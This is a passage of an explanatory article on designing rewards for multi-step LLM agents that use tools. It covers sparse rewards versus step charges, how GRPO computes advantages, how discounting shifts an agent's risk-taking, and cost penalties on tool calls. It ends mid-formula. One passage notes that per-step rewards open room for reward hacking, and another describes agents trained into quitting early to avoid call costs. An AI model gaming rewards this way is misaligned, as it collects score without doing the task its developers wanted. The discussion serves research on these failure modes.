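# Designing sparse and cost-based rewards for AI agents that use tools over many steps

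## What a reward has to do for an agent that takes many steps

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use this method to train AI agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that work through a task by calling outside programs, such as search engines and code runners, before they answer. Designing a reward means deciding what earns a score, how much it earns, and when. This is fairly easy for a model that gives one answer to one question, because there is only one thing to score. It is harder for an agent, which may take a hundred actions before it produces anything that a program could check.

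### The agent loop

An agent with a search engine and a code runner might be asked which country on the Baltic Sea had the fastest growth in electricity use per person between 2000 and 2020. The agent searches for electricity statistics and gets a table of national totals. It also needs population figures, so it searches for those. It writes a short program to divide one table by the other, but the program crashes because the two tables spell a country's name differently. The agent fixes the program and runs it again, and this time it prints nine growth rates. The agent's fifth and last tool call is a search to check the highest rate against a second source. It then submits the name of a country as its answer.

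At each step, the model reads everything so far and writes either a tool call or a final answer. If it writes a call, the software around the model (the harness) runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning's standard vocabulary for such a process to language models. The state, $s_t$, is the full condition of the world at step $t$, including every page the search engine could return and every file in the code runner. The agent sees only part of the state, through observations, which here are the search results and error messages that come back. An action, $a_t$, is what the agent does next. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as either a tool with its arguments or a "finish" action that carries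 the final answer. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, gives the probability of each possible action after a given history. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model itself, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the record of the whole attempt, from the question to the submitted answer.

The horizon, $T$, is the number of steps over which the agent's choices affect the reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that the older practice of tuning a chatbot on human preferences has a horizon of exactly 1, because the episode ends after the model reads a prompt, writes a reply, and receives a score. Most of the difficulties described below arise because an agent that takes many steps has a horizon greater than 1.

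Two terms remain. The return is the sum of all the rewards in a trajectory. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, $\gamma$, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for only 0.37, so discounting alone slightly favours short attempts. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training long-horizon agents, sets $\gamma$ to 1 and gives no reward before the last step, so the return is the final reward, 0 or 1.

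### Three rewards for the same attempt

The simplest reward for the Baltic question pays 1 for the right country and 0 for anything else. It is a sparse reward, since it separates good behaviour from bad only at the end. A cost-based reward starts from the same payment and subtracts a price $c$ for each tool call. A third design adds points for progress on the way, say 0.1 for each of the two tables that the agent finds and 0.1 for a program that runs without an error. Here is what three attempts would earn, with $c$ at 0.02:

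| Attempt | Success only | Success minus 0.02 per call | Success plus progress points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five calls, right answer | 1 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Five calls, wrong answer | 0 | −0.10 | 0.3 |
| No calls, wrong guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three designs rank the run with the right answer highest, but they rank the two failed runs differently. The success-only reward gives the same score to an agent that did nearly everything right and one that guessed. Progress points rank the nearly correct run above the guess, while the penalty for tool calls ranks it below.

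Xu and colleagues give a general cost-aware objective. In slightly simpler notation, training should make this average as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda\, C(\tau)\big]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task itself, $C$ is the cost of the attempt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce. The cost can be the number of calls, the delay, the fees for outside services, or the risk. The factor $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. If $C$ counts tool calls, $\lambda$ is the penalty per call, $c$. At $\lambda = 0$, only the task reward remains. Any progress points are part of $R_{\text{task}}$.

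Because training maximises the average reward, a policy can make up for wrong answers by using fewer calls. Suppose one policy answers 60% of questions correctly with ten calls each, and another answers 50% with three. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.02$ per call, the first scores 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and the second 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44, so training favours the less accurate policy. With a penalty of 0.01, the more accurate policy scores higher, 0.50 against 0.47. Any value of $\lambda$ sets how many wrong answers a saved call is worth, though the designer may not have meant to decide that.

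### From rewards to training

A reward changes nothing until a training procedure converts it into adjustments of the weights. The usual family of methods, policy gradients, follows this rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected return, which training is meant to increase. The second factor in the sum is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The first factor, $A$, is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged.

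The baseline has to come from somewhere. One option is to train a second network, a value model, to predict the return from any given state. Wang and colleagues list the drawbacks: such a model is often about as large as the policy itself, and its predictions are hard to get right when responses are long. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group supplies its own baseline. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$,

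$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_M)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_M) + \epsilon}$$

where $M$ is the number of attempts, std is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the agent tries the Baltic question four times under the success-only reward, and only the first attempt succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If three attempts had succeeded, the single failure would have received −1.73 and each success +0.58. Attempts with the rarer outcome in a group always get the larger advantage in absolute value. The absolute size of the reward hardly matters, because a reward of 10 for success instead of 1 would give the same advantages.

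If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from four complete trajectories. Four successes give the same result. GRPO can therefore learn only from tasks that the current policy solves sometimes but not always. DAPO, a later variant that Wang and colleagues describe, filters and resamples attempts to get more informative batches, which helps as long as some groups contain both successes and failures.

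The formula also gives every step in an attempt the same $A_i$, which may be the more awkward consequence for agents. In the successful run above, the program that crashed gets +1.73, the same as the corrected program that produced the answer. In a failed run that found both tables but divided them the wrong way round, the two good searches get −0.58 along with the bad division. This tends to even out over enough attempts, though it can take a great many, because good searches appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones and the pushes add up in their favour.

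The same advantage can also produce different amounts of change at different steps. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected size of an update grows with the policy's uncertainty. For a choice among actions with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the expected squared length of the gradient, measured at the model's output scores, is $1 - \sum p_k^2$. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two actions and about 0.1 for a choice the policy makes with 95% confidence. Confident, correct steps therefore get little reinforcement, while uncertain steps, where the signal is noisiest, change the weights most.

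### What a long task does to the signal

A success-or-failure reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt. That is little information for judging which of five tool calls helped, and almost nothing for judging a hundred, and an attempt with a hundred calls also takes far longer to run. Working out which steps led to the final success or failure is called the credit assignment problem, and several methods now try to divide the reward among individual calls.

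The other difficulty is exploration, because the agent may hardly ever succeed. If each step goes right with probability 0.95 and a single mistake ruins the attempt, a five-step task succeeds 77% of the time, and 64% of four-attempt groups contain both a success and a failure. For a hundred-step task, the success rate falls to 0.6%, and only about one group in forty contains any success. The other groups produce advantages of zero, so the computing time spent on them is wasted. Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, as the one with the crashed program did, so their success rate falls more slowly than this. But a policy that starts out too weak for a task can stay at zero successes indefinitely, because the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

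*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and finds that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps. This is their reading of the literature, and they did not measure how quickly the information declines, but it does agree with the arithmetic. Adding signals for individual steps also creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because each extra reward is one more thing an agent can collect without doing the job.

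### How long the tasks are now

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against human time. There is no fixed ratio between this horizon, measured in human hours, and $T$, which counts an agent's steps. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions.

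In March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to METR's task set, which has few very long tasks, many of them with guessed human completion times, and which the best models already mostly solve. In May, METR added a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

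The best agents of early 2026 could do roughly a day's work on a self-contained technical task, though that estimate is very uncertain. Estimates are lower for ordinary work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Tasks must be much shorter for agents to succeed 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the companies' own data to estimate that length at about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

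Part of the gap comes from the kind of task. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can evaluate. These are also the tasks on which a designer can give a reward of 1 for success and trust that the agent succeeded. When METR scored agents' work holistically instead of by algorithm, performance dropped substantially.

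## Choosing between a reward for success and a charge for every step

The success-only reward gives an agent a reward for reaching the goal. Researchers in robotics and planning often give no reward for success and instead subtract 1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the attempt. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a similar penalty for each proof step. The choice between the two rewards can affect how soon an agent first finds the goal and how much risk it takes to get there quickly, even though both are easy to write and seem to specify the same task.

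### Three ways to write "reach the goal"

Suppose an agent reaches the goal after $k$ steps. It could earn any of these returns:

- A goal reward without discounting gives 1, whatever $k$ is.
- A goal reward with discount factor $\gamma$ gives $\gamma^k$.
- A charge of 1 per step gives $-k$.

The first return is the same for short and long routes, so it gives the agent no reason to be quick. Koenig (1997) points out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, a doctoral thesis on robot planning, that a goal reward must therefore be discounted for the agent to learn shortest paths, while a step charge works with or without discounting. (Koenig leaves the first step undiscounted and gets $\gamma^{k-1}$, which ranks plans in the same order.) When every action has one fixed result, the discounted goal reward and the step charge both favour the smallest $k$, but they can favour different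 plans when outcomes depend on chance.

People disagree about whether a step charge is sparse. Koenig calls it denser than a reward for success, because the agent receives a nonzero reward at every step. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it an extreme form of sparse reward, because every step receives the same −1 and only the total distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. That description fits the definition of sparse used here, since a −1 after the seventh step doesn't indicate whether that step was a good idea. But for some learning methods, receiving the −1 before the agent has ever reached the goal makes a large difference.

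### Finding the goal for the first time

Q-learning is one of those methods. It keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The number estimates how much reward is still to come if the agent takes that action and acts well afterwards. In the simplest version, the agent always takes the action with the highest number, breaks ties at random, and then updates the entry it has just used. If the action earned a reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the new entry is

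$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose every table entry starts at 0 and the only reward is 1 at the goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, each action earns 0 and leads to a state whose entries are all 0, so no entry changes. The table therefore keeps no record of where the agent has been, all actions tie, and the agent wanders at random. In some environments, the average time to reach the goal this way grows exponentially with the number of states, $n$. Koenig credits this observation to Steven Whitehead, who published it in 1991.

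If we instead charge 1 per action and change nothing else, the first action's entry drops from 0 to −1. If the agent returns to that state, it takes an action it hasn't tried, because those entries are still 0. Koenig and Simmons proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996) that this change makes the problem tractable. Koenig's thesis gives the bounds. With a goal reward and a table of zeros, the average number of actions before the first success is at least exponential in $n$ in the worst environments. With a step charge, the worst case grows as $n^3$, with or without discounting, and the bound is tight, meaning that some environments do take that long.

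The gap is huge even in small environments. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe a row of states in which one action leads a step forward and the others lead back, one to each earlier state. With ten states in the row, a random walk needs about 703,000 actions on average to reach the end. An explorer that remembers what it has tried can get there in 165, even if it tries every wrong action before the right one. Q-learning with a step charge may need more, but only by a constant factor as the row gets longer. Koenig and Simmons also prove that no method without prior knowledge of the environment has a worst case that grows more slowly than $n^3$ across all environments.

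Koenig shows that the charge is not essential. A discounted goal reward also becomes tractable if every entry starts at 1 instead of 0, because the first update then lowers the entry from 1 to $\gamma$. In both cases the table starts out too optimistic, and lowering an entry after a visit steers the agent toward actions it has tried less. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat generalize this in *Reward function and initial values*. If the ordinary reward per step is $r$, the entries far from the goal settle near $r/(1-\gamma)$. Starting values above this level produce systematic exploration, values equal to it produce a random walk, and values below it make the agent go round in circles, because the states it has already visited have higher values than the rest.

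In a simulated maze of 20 by 20 squares, averaged over 50 runs, a mouse given a goal reward found the cheese sooner in the first trials if its starting values were optimistic rather than neutral. But it kept exploring, and in later trials it took more steps than a mouse with neutral values. Later theoretical work uses optimism too, but keeps it separate from the task reward. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a reading list that begins with the first version of Koenig and Simmons's result, goes on to methods that add an allowance for uncertainty to the agent's observed rewards.

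### Why GRPO gets no such help

Under GRPO, a charge per tool call doesn't make a language model explore in the same way. GRPO has no table of values that start too high and drop after bad results. The charges affect training only after the attempts are over, when GRPO compares their totals.

Suppose four attempts at a research question all fail after reaching a limit of 40 calls. Under a step charge, each has a return of −40. Because the returns are identical, the policy learns no more from the group than it would from four zeros under a goal reward.

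An LLM agent avoids some repetition within an attempt because the text it reads before each step includes its earlier failed searches. This happens under any reward, though, and the next attempt begins without that text. The assumptions behind the $n^3$ bound don't fit LLM agents either. Koenig and Simmons assume that the agent can recognise a state it has visited before, can get from any state to any other, and begins with no knowledge of what its actions do. An LLM agent's history gets longer with every call, so in that sense it never returns to the same state, and it knows a lot about search engines before training starts.

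The charge can also do harm, because an LLM agent can usually stop at any point. In Koenig's setting an attempt ends only at the goal, but an agent with a "finish" action can submit a wrong answer after five calls and avoid further charges. If four failed attempts stop after 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls, their returns are −5, −10, −20 and −40, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1.03, +0.65, −0.09 and −1.59. These advantages produce a strong gradient that trains the agent to give up sooner.

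The same four numbers could also come from a group in which the three shorter attempts succeeded and the last ran out of calls. Training would then favour the quick successes, as the designer presumably wanted, but would slightly discourage a correct answer that took 20 calls. A success-only reward would have given all three successes +0.58.

A step charge helps in groups where every attempt succeeds, because it still rewards short successes more than long ones. Under GRPO, it therefore mostly makes a capable agent faster and does very little for an agent that never succeeds.

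### Traps and the effect of discounting

A quick route may end somewhere the agent can't get out of. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied environments with such traps, like a steep slope for an outdoor robot or a staircase for an indoor one. The designer mainly wants the robot to arrive, and cares about travel time only after that. They show that with an undiscounted step charge, if some plan is certain to reach the goal, then the plan with the highest expected reward is certain to reach it too. With discounting, neither the step charge nor the goal reward guarantees this.

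Without discounting, an agent that is trapped forever at a cost of 1 per step has an infinite total cost. A plan with even a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap therefore has an infinite expected cost, and it loses to any plan that is certain to reach the goal in a finite average time. With a discount factor of 0.95, a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to only $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so a plan that risks the trap can be better if its route is fast enough.

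A little algebra shows that, with discounting, the two rewards fail in exactly the same cases. If the agent arrives after $k$ steps, the discounted charges add up to

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

This is a constant plus a positive multiple of $\gamma^k$, the discounted goal reward. The formula also covers a trapped agent, for which $k = \infty$ and $\gamma^k = 0$. The two rewards therefore rank all plans identically, including those that may never reach the goal.

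Koenig's thesis explains how discounting affects an agent's attitude to risk. Maximising $\gamma^k$ on average is the same as charging for each step and then applying a convex exponential utility function to the total. An agent with a convex utility function favours risk, because it gains more from an unusually short attempt than it loses from an equally unusual long one. In Koenig's example, a robot arm has to build a stack of three blocks in the right colours. One plan always takes six minutes. Another relies on a move that fails nine times out of ten, and it takes 21 minutes on average but only three if the arm is lucky. The six-minute plan is best for any discount factor above about 0.39 per minute, and the 21-minute plan is best only below about 0.01. Nobody would choose such low factors, but in this example a dropped block can always be picked up again. Where a failure is permanent,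 much milder discounting is enough to make the agent prefer the riskier plan.

### Two routes to the same answer

An agent needs data to answer a research question and can get it in two ways. The safe route is to collect the figures page by page, which takes 20 calls and always works. The fast route is a bulk download, which takes 5 calls and works 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, the website permanently blocks the agent, which then can't answer the question. The table below shows what each route earns on average. In the rows with a reward for success, a blocked agent stops after its fifth call. In the rows with a charge of 1 per call, it keeps making calls until it reaches the limit, if there is one.

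| Reward | Safe route | Fast route | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, no discount | 1 | 0.70 | Safe |
| 1 for success, discount factor 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.54 | Fast |
| 1 for success, minus 0.03 per call | 0.40 | 0.55 | Fast |
| −1 per call, no limit | −20 | −∞ | Safe |
| −1 per call, discount factor 0.95, no limit | −12.8 | −9.2 | Fast |
| −1 per call, limit of 40 calls | −20 | −15.5 | Fast |
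| −1 per call, limit of 100 calls | −20 | −33.5 | Safe |

The discounted goal reward favours the fast route whenever $0.7\gamma^5 > \gamma^{20}$, that is, for any discount factor below about 0.977. A factor of 0.99 would be safe here, but not for a much longer task. If the slow route took 200 calls and the fast route 50, a factor of 0.99 would score them at 0.13 and 0.42, and training would favour the riskier fast route. A designer who copies a discount factor from a short task to a long one may therefore unknowingly change how much risk the agent takes. Setting $\gamma$ to 1, as Wang and colleagues did for their long-horizon agents, avoids the problem.

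A penalty of $c$ per call has a similar effect. The safe route scores $1 - 20c$ and the fast one $0.7 - 5c$, so the fast route scores higher when $c$ is above 0.02.

Koenig and Liu's guarantee for the pure step charge requires the charge for a failed attempt to be unlimited, but no real training run lets an attempt go on forever. If a failed attempt is charged $F$ in total, the fast route's average charge is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3F$, which exceeds the safe route's 20 only when $F$ is greater than 55. With a limit of 40 calls, $F$ can be at most 40, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though an engineer probably set the limit only to save computing time. An added penalty of more than 15 for running out of calls would make the safe route the better one again.

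Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, consider the case where every plan might end in a trap and so has an infinite expected cost, which means a pure step charge can't tell the plans apart. They add a penalty for failure, $D$, and let the agent accept it and stop whenever continuing would cost at least as much. They prove that if $D$ is high enough, the best policy is the one with the highest chance of reaching the goal and, among those, the lowest cost. A high $D$ suits their example of climbing Everest, where failure can mean death, but not their example of getting to a concert, where failure loses only the price of the ticket and it would be silly to hire a private jet to be sure of arriving.

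In the two-route example, suppose each call costs 1, a failure costs $D$ on top, and a blocked agent stops at once. If $D$ is below about 7, the best policy is to give up before the first call. Between 7 and 50 the fast route is best, and above 50 the safe one is. These are the same thresholds as before in different units. A reward of 1 for success minus $c$ per call can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{success}] - cN = 1 - c\,\Big(N + \tfrac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{failure}]\Big)$$

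where $N$ is the number of calls and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So paying 1 for success and charging 0.02 per call is the same design as charging 1 per call and 50 for a failure. Under GRPO, the two would even produce practically the same updates. Once failure has a price, it no longer matters much whether the designer writes the reward as a payment or as a charge. What matters is how many calls a failure is worth, and somebody has to decide that on purpose.

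### What happened on robots

Vasan and colleagues tested the step charge against two alternatives on Reacher, a standard simulation in which an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. The first alternative, the guiding reward, subtracted points in proportion to the distance from the target and added 1 for each step inside it. The second gave 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The step charge gave −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and had almost stopped moving. All the agents used the same settings and learned with soft actor-critic, which trains a value network along with the policy and reuses stored experience. The researchers trained agents 30 times with each reward on an easy version of the task and 30 times on a hard version with a smaller target.

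The agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, while those with the step charge learned slowest and varied the most from run to run. Once trained, however, the step-charge agents reached the target about three times as fast as the guiding-reward agents on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed there longer. When Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the guiding reward, the step-charge policies did about as well as the guiding-reward policies on the easy version and better on the hard one.

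This is decent evidence that a reward can speed up learning and still lead to a worse final policy. It is weaker evidence about the step charge, because the experiment changed more than the reward. Only the step-charge agents had to nearly stop before an attempt could end, and the other agents struggled to do that. The step-charge agents also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so they didn't strictly optimise the undiscounted charge that Koenig and Liu's guarantee requires.

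Their treatment of the time limit is probably the most useful part for anyone training tool-using agents. When an arm ran out of time, the software moved it to a new starting position but kept the same target and kept counting steps. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 per restart, an arm that timed out three times and then took 25 steps had a return of −385. The steps in a failed attempt therefore still counted against the arm after a timeout. If a harness did the same for the research agent, restarting it with the website unblocked after 40 wasted calls, the fast route would average 22.1 calls and the safe route would score better. This requires treating the whole chain of restarts as one trajectory, and it works only if a restart undoes the damage.

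Because the step charges carry over from one try to the next, the designer can change the time limit without changing the task. Vasan and colleagues recommend tuning the limit and found a way to do so before training. They let the untrained policy act at random for 20,000 steps under different limits and counted how often it reached the goal. A longer limit gives each try more time, but it also leaves the arm stuck for longer in places where nothing useful happens. In simulation, the limits that let the untrained policy reach the goal more often also led to better learning.

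They then used ten hits per 20,000 steps as a threshold for four real robots that learned from camera images. A Franka arm averaged 12.6 hits with a time limit of 3 seconds, 13.0 with 6 seconds and 7.8 with 30 seconds. All four robots learned their tasks, in five runs each, with 1 to 4.5 hours of robot experience. But Vasan and colleagues chose time limits that were expected to work, so the robot results show only that enough hits accompanied success. The evidence that too few hits predict failure comes from the simulations. On the two real arms where they compared the rewards, the policies trained on the step charge were only marginally faster.

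*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a link. In many standard environments, an agent can find a good policy by estimating how well each action turns out if it acts at random afterwards, then planning at most a few steps ahead. The amount of experience needed grows exponentially with this "effective horizon", which is typically much shorter than the full task. The difficulty of learning therefore depends more on what the starting policy achieves by chance than on the number of steps in the task.

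For a language model, the equivalent of the hit rate is how often the model solves the training tasks before any reinforcement learning. The robots' threshold of ten successes in 20,000 steps can't be applied directly. At 40 calls per attempt, it would be ten successes in 500 attempts, or 2%, and only about 8% of groups of four would contain a success. Soft actor-critic can store a rare success and learn from it many times, while basic GRPO uses each group for the current update and then collects new ones, so it would probably need a higher rate. Measuring the success rate with a few hundred attempts before training takes little compute compared with a training run, and it also shows how often the agent fails because it runs out of calls.

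## Pricing tool calls, tokens and time

After deciding how many extra calls are worth making to avoid one failure, a designer still has to choose what to penalize, which attempts to penalize, and how many calls count as too many. The simplest design, a fixed penalty for every call in every attempt, can train an agent to stop using its tools altogether. Most of the designs below are meant to keep the savings while avoiding that problem.

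### What to charge for

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey, describe an agent's cost as roughly

$$\text{Cost} \approx \alpha N_{\text{tok}} + \text{Cost}_{\text{tool}} + \text{Cost}_{\text{mem}} + \text{Cost}_{\text{retry}}$$

where $N_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes, $\alpha$ is the cost per token, and the other terms cover tools, memory and retries whenever the agent uses them.

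Processing tool output also costs money. The output of each call stays in the model's context, so the model processes it again at every later step. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CARE-PO* with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on GAIA, a set of questions that need web searches, files and code. Per question, the model made 8.3 calls, wrote about 1,900 tokens and got back about 13,100 tokens of tool output. Over all its steps it processed 104,400 tokens, 55 times as many as it wrote. A price per call charges the same for the first of eight calls as for the last, even though the model processes the first call's output eight times and the last call's only once. Still, the number of calls was a decent proxy for the tokens processed. When Ye and colleagues trained the model to make 59% fewer calls, the tokens it processed fell by 67%.

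Counting calls works badly when some calls cost far more than others. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small model to solve tasks by delegating to search engines, code runners and larger models such as GPT-5. They charge for money and time instead:

$$r_{\text{compute}} = -\$(\tau), \qquad r_{\text{latency}} = -\text{Clock}(\tau)$$

$\$(\tau)$ is the dollar cost of attempt $\tau$, with all tokens converted at market prices, and $\text{Clock}(\tau)$ is how long the attempt took. The method rescales both quantities within each group of attempts so that the lowest value becomes 1 and the highest becomes 0. It then multiplies each by a weight that reflects the user's preferences and adds the results to the reward for solving the task. Users can also give weights to particular tools. An attempt that fails gets a total reward of 0.

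Suppose the weights are 1 for success, 0.5 for money and 0.2 for time. One attempt succeeds for \$0.10 in 60 seconds, another succeeds for \$0.30 in 30 seconds, and a third fails for \$0.05 in 20 seconds. Money and time are each rescaled so that the lowest value scores 1 and the highest scores 0. The money scores are then 0.8, 0 and 1, and the time scores are 0, 0.75 and 1. The cheaper success earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.40, the faster one earns 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.15, and the failure earns nothing.

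Rescaling lets the designer combine dollars and seconds without choosing an exchange rate between them, but it discards the size of the differences. If the cheapest and most expensive attempts in a group differ by one cent, that cent counts as much as a dollar would in another group. Elapsed time also depends on how busy the servers are, so two identical attempts can earn different rewards.

Su and colleagues varied the prices and the available tools between training tasks so that the model would learn to respond to prices and not just memorise which tools were cheap. The resulting 8-billion-weight model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. GPT-5 scored 35.1%, and the smaller model was 2.5 times as cost-efficient. The result is impressive for a small model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cost terms, because the models used for comparison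 weren't trained as orchestrators.

### How a flat price leads to tool avoidance

With a flat price of $c$ per call, an attempt that makes $N$ calls earns 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus $cN$. Suppose $c$ is 0.01 and an agent succeeds 10% of the time on a task that needs 20 calls. Trying the task earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 on average. Submitting any answer without making a call earns 0, so the best policy is to quit immediately, a failure called tool avoidance. With practice the agent might reach a 90% success rate and earn 0.7 on average, but it gets no practice if it quits. Trying earns more than quitting only when the success rate is higher than $cN$, so a flat price discourages tool use most on hard tasks, which tend to need more calls and have lower success rates.

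The obvious remedy is a lower price. At $c = 0.001$ the same task is worth 0.1 − 0.02 = +0.08, and quitting is no longer the best policy. Under GRPO, however, a lower price may hardly help. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, their rewards differ only by $cN_i$. Both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are then proportional to $c$, which cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{\bar N - N_i}{\text{std}(N_1, \dots, N_M)}$$

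Here $\bar N$ is the group's average number of calls. Attempts with 4, 6, 8 and 10 calls get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether a call costs 0.01 or 0.0001. (The tiny constant in GRPO's denominator matters only if the price is close to zero.)

Suppose that in a group of four, one attempt quits at once and the other three make 20 calls each. If those three fail, the quitter's advantage is +1.73 whatever the price per call, the same as for a single success in a group of failures. With a success rate of 10%, all three fail 73% of the time. Averaged over all outcomes, the quitter's advantage is +1.18 at a price of 0.01 and +1.10 at 0.001, even though trying earns more than quitting on average at the lower price. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty for extra calls stays in proportion to the price. With these variants, the four attempts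 in the earlier example would get ±0.03 and ±0.01 at a price of 0.01.

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, derive the same cancellation for groups in which every attempt is correct. They object that it gives negative advantages to correct answers, so a correct attempt becomes less likely just because it used more calls than the others. Some of this is unavoidable, since a penalty on calls can only reduce them by making attempts that use more calls less likely. The problem is that a trivial difference in calls can produce as large an update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

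Their remedy is to calculate one advantage for accuracy and another for efficiency, and to limit the second by the first. For a correct attempt,

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} + \beta\, \text{clip}\big(A_i^{\text{eff}},\, \pm(\delta |A_i^{\text{acc}}| + \eta)\big)$$

where "clip" cuts off any value outside the range, $\beta$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.99 and $\eta$ is 0.0001. If three of four attempts succeed, each success has an accuracy advantage of 0.58. The efficiency term can move it down to about 0.06 or up to 1.09 but can't make it negative. If all four succeed, the accuracy advantage is 0 and the efficiency term is at most 0.00009, so the price practically disappears. AdaTIR also charges only correct attempts, and only on tasks that the group solves more than 20% of the time.

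Fang and Sun tested this on mathematics problems with a Python tool. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, calls per problem by their model with 7 billion weights fell from 0.83 to 0.02, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. When they trained a smaller model with the price directly in the reward, the gradients exploded near step 1,100 and training collapsed. This collapse is better evidence for the clipping than that experiment's accuracy scores, which differ by one to two questions out of 30 on each AIME test.

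AdaTIR still sometimes failed to use the tool when it was needed. This accounted for 92% of the AdaTIR errors on GSM8K that Fang and Sun classified, compared with 33% for the model trained without a penalty for tool calls.

### Comparing with the cheapest correct attempt

If the penalty for tool calls applies only to correct attempts, the agent no longer gains by quitting early, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether it made twenty calls or none. Several methods also compare the number of calls with what the task seemed to need, and penalize only the excess.

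*OTC* (2025) introduced the best-known of these methods, OTC-PO, which rewards correct answers more when they take fewer tool calls. The aim is high "tool productivity", which Fang and Sun calculate as accuracy divided by the average number of calls. According to Ye and colleagues, OTC-PO compares the number of calls in each attempt with the lowest number among the correct attempts in its group.

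Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, use a similar comparison. They multiply the reward for a correct attempt by

$$d + (1-d)\, e^{-\beta (N - N_{\min})}$$

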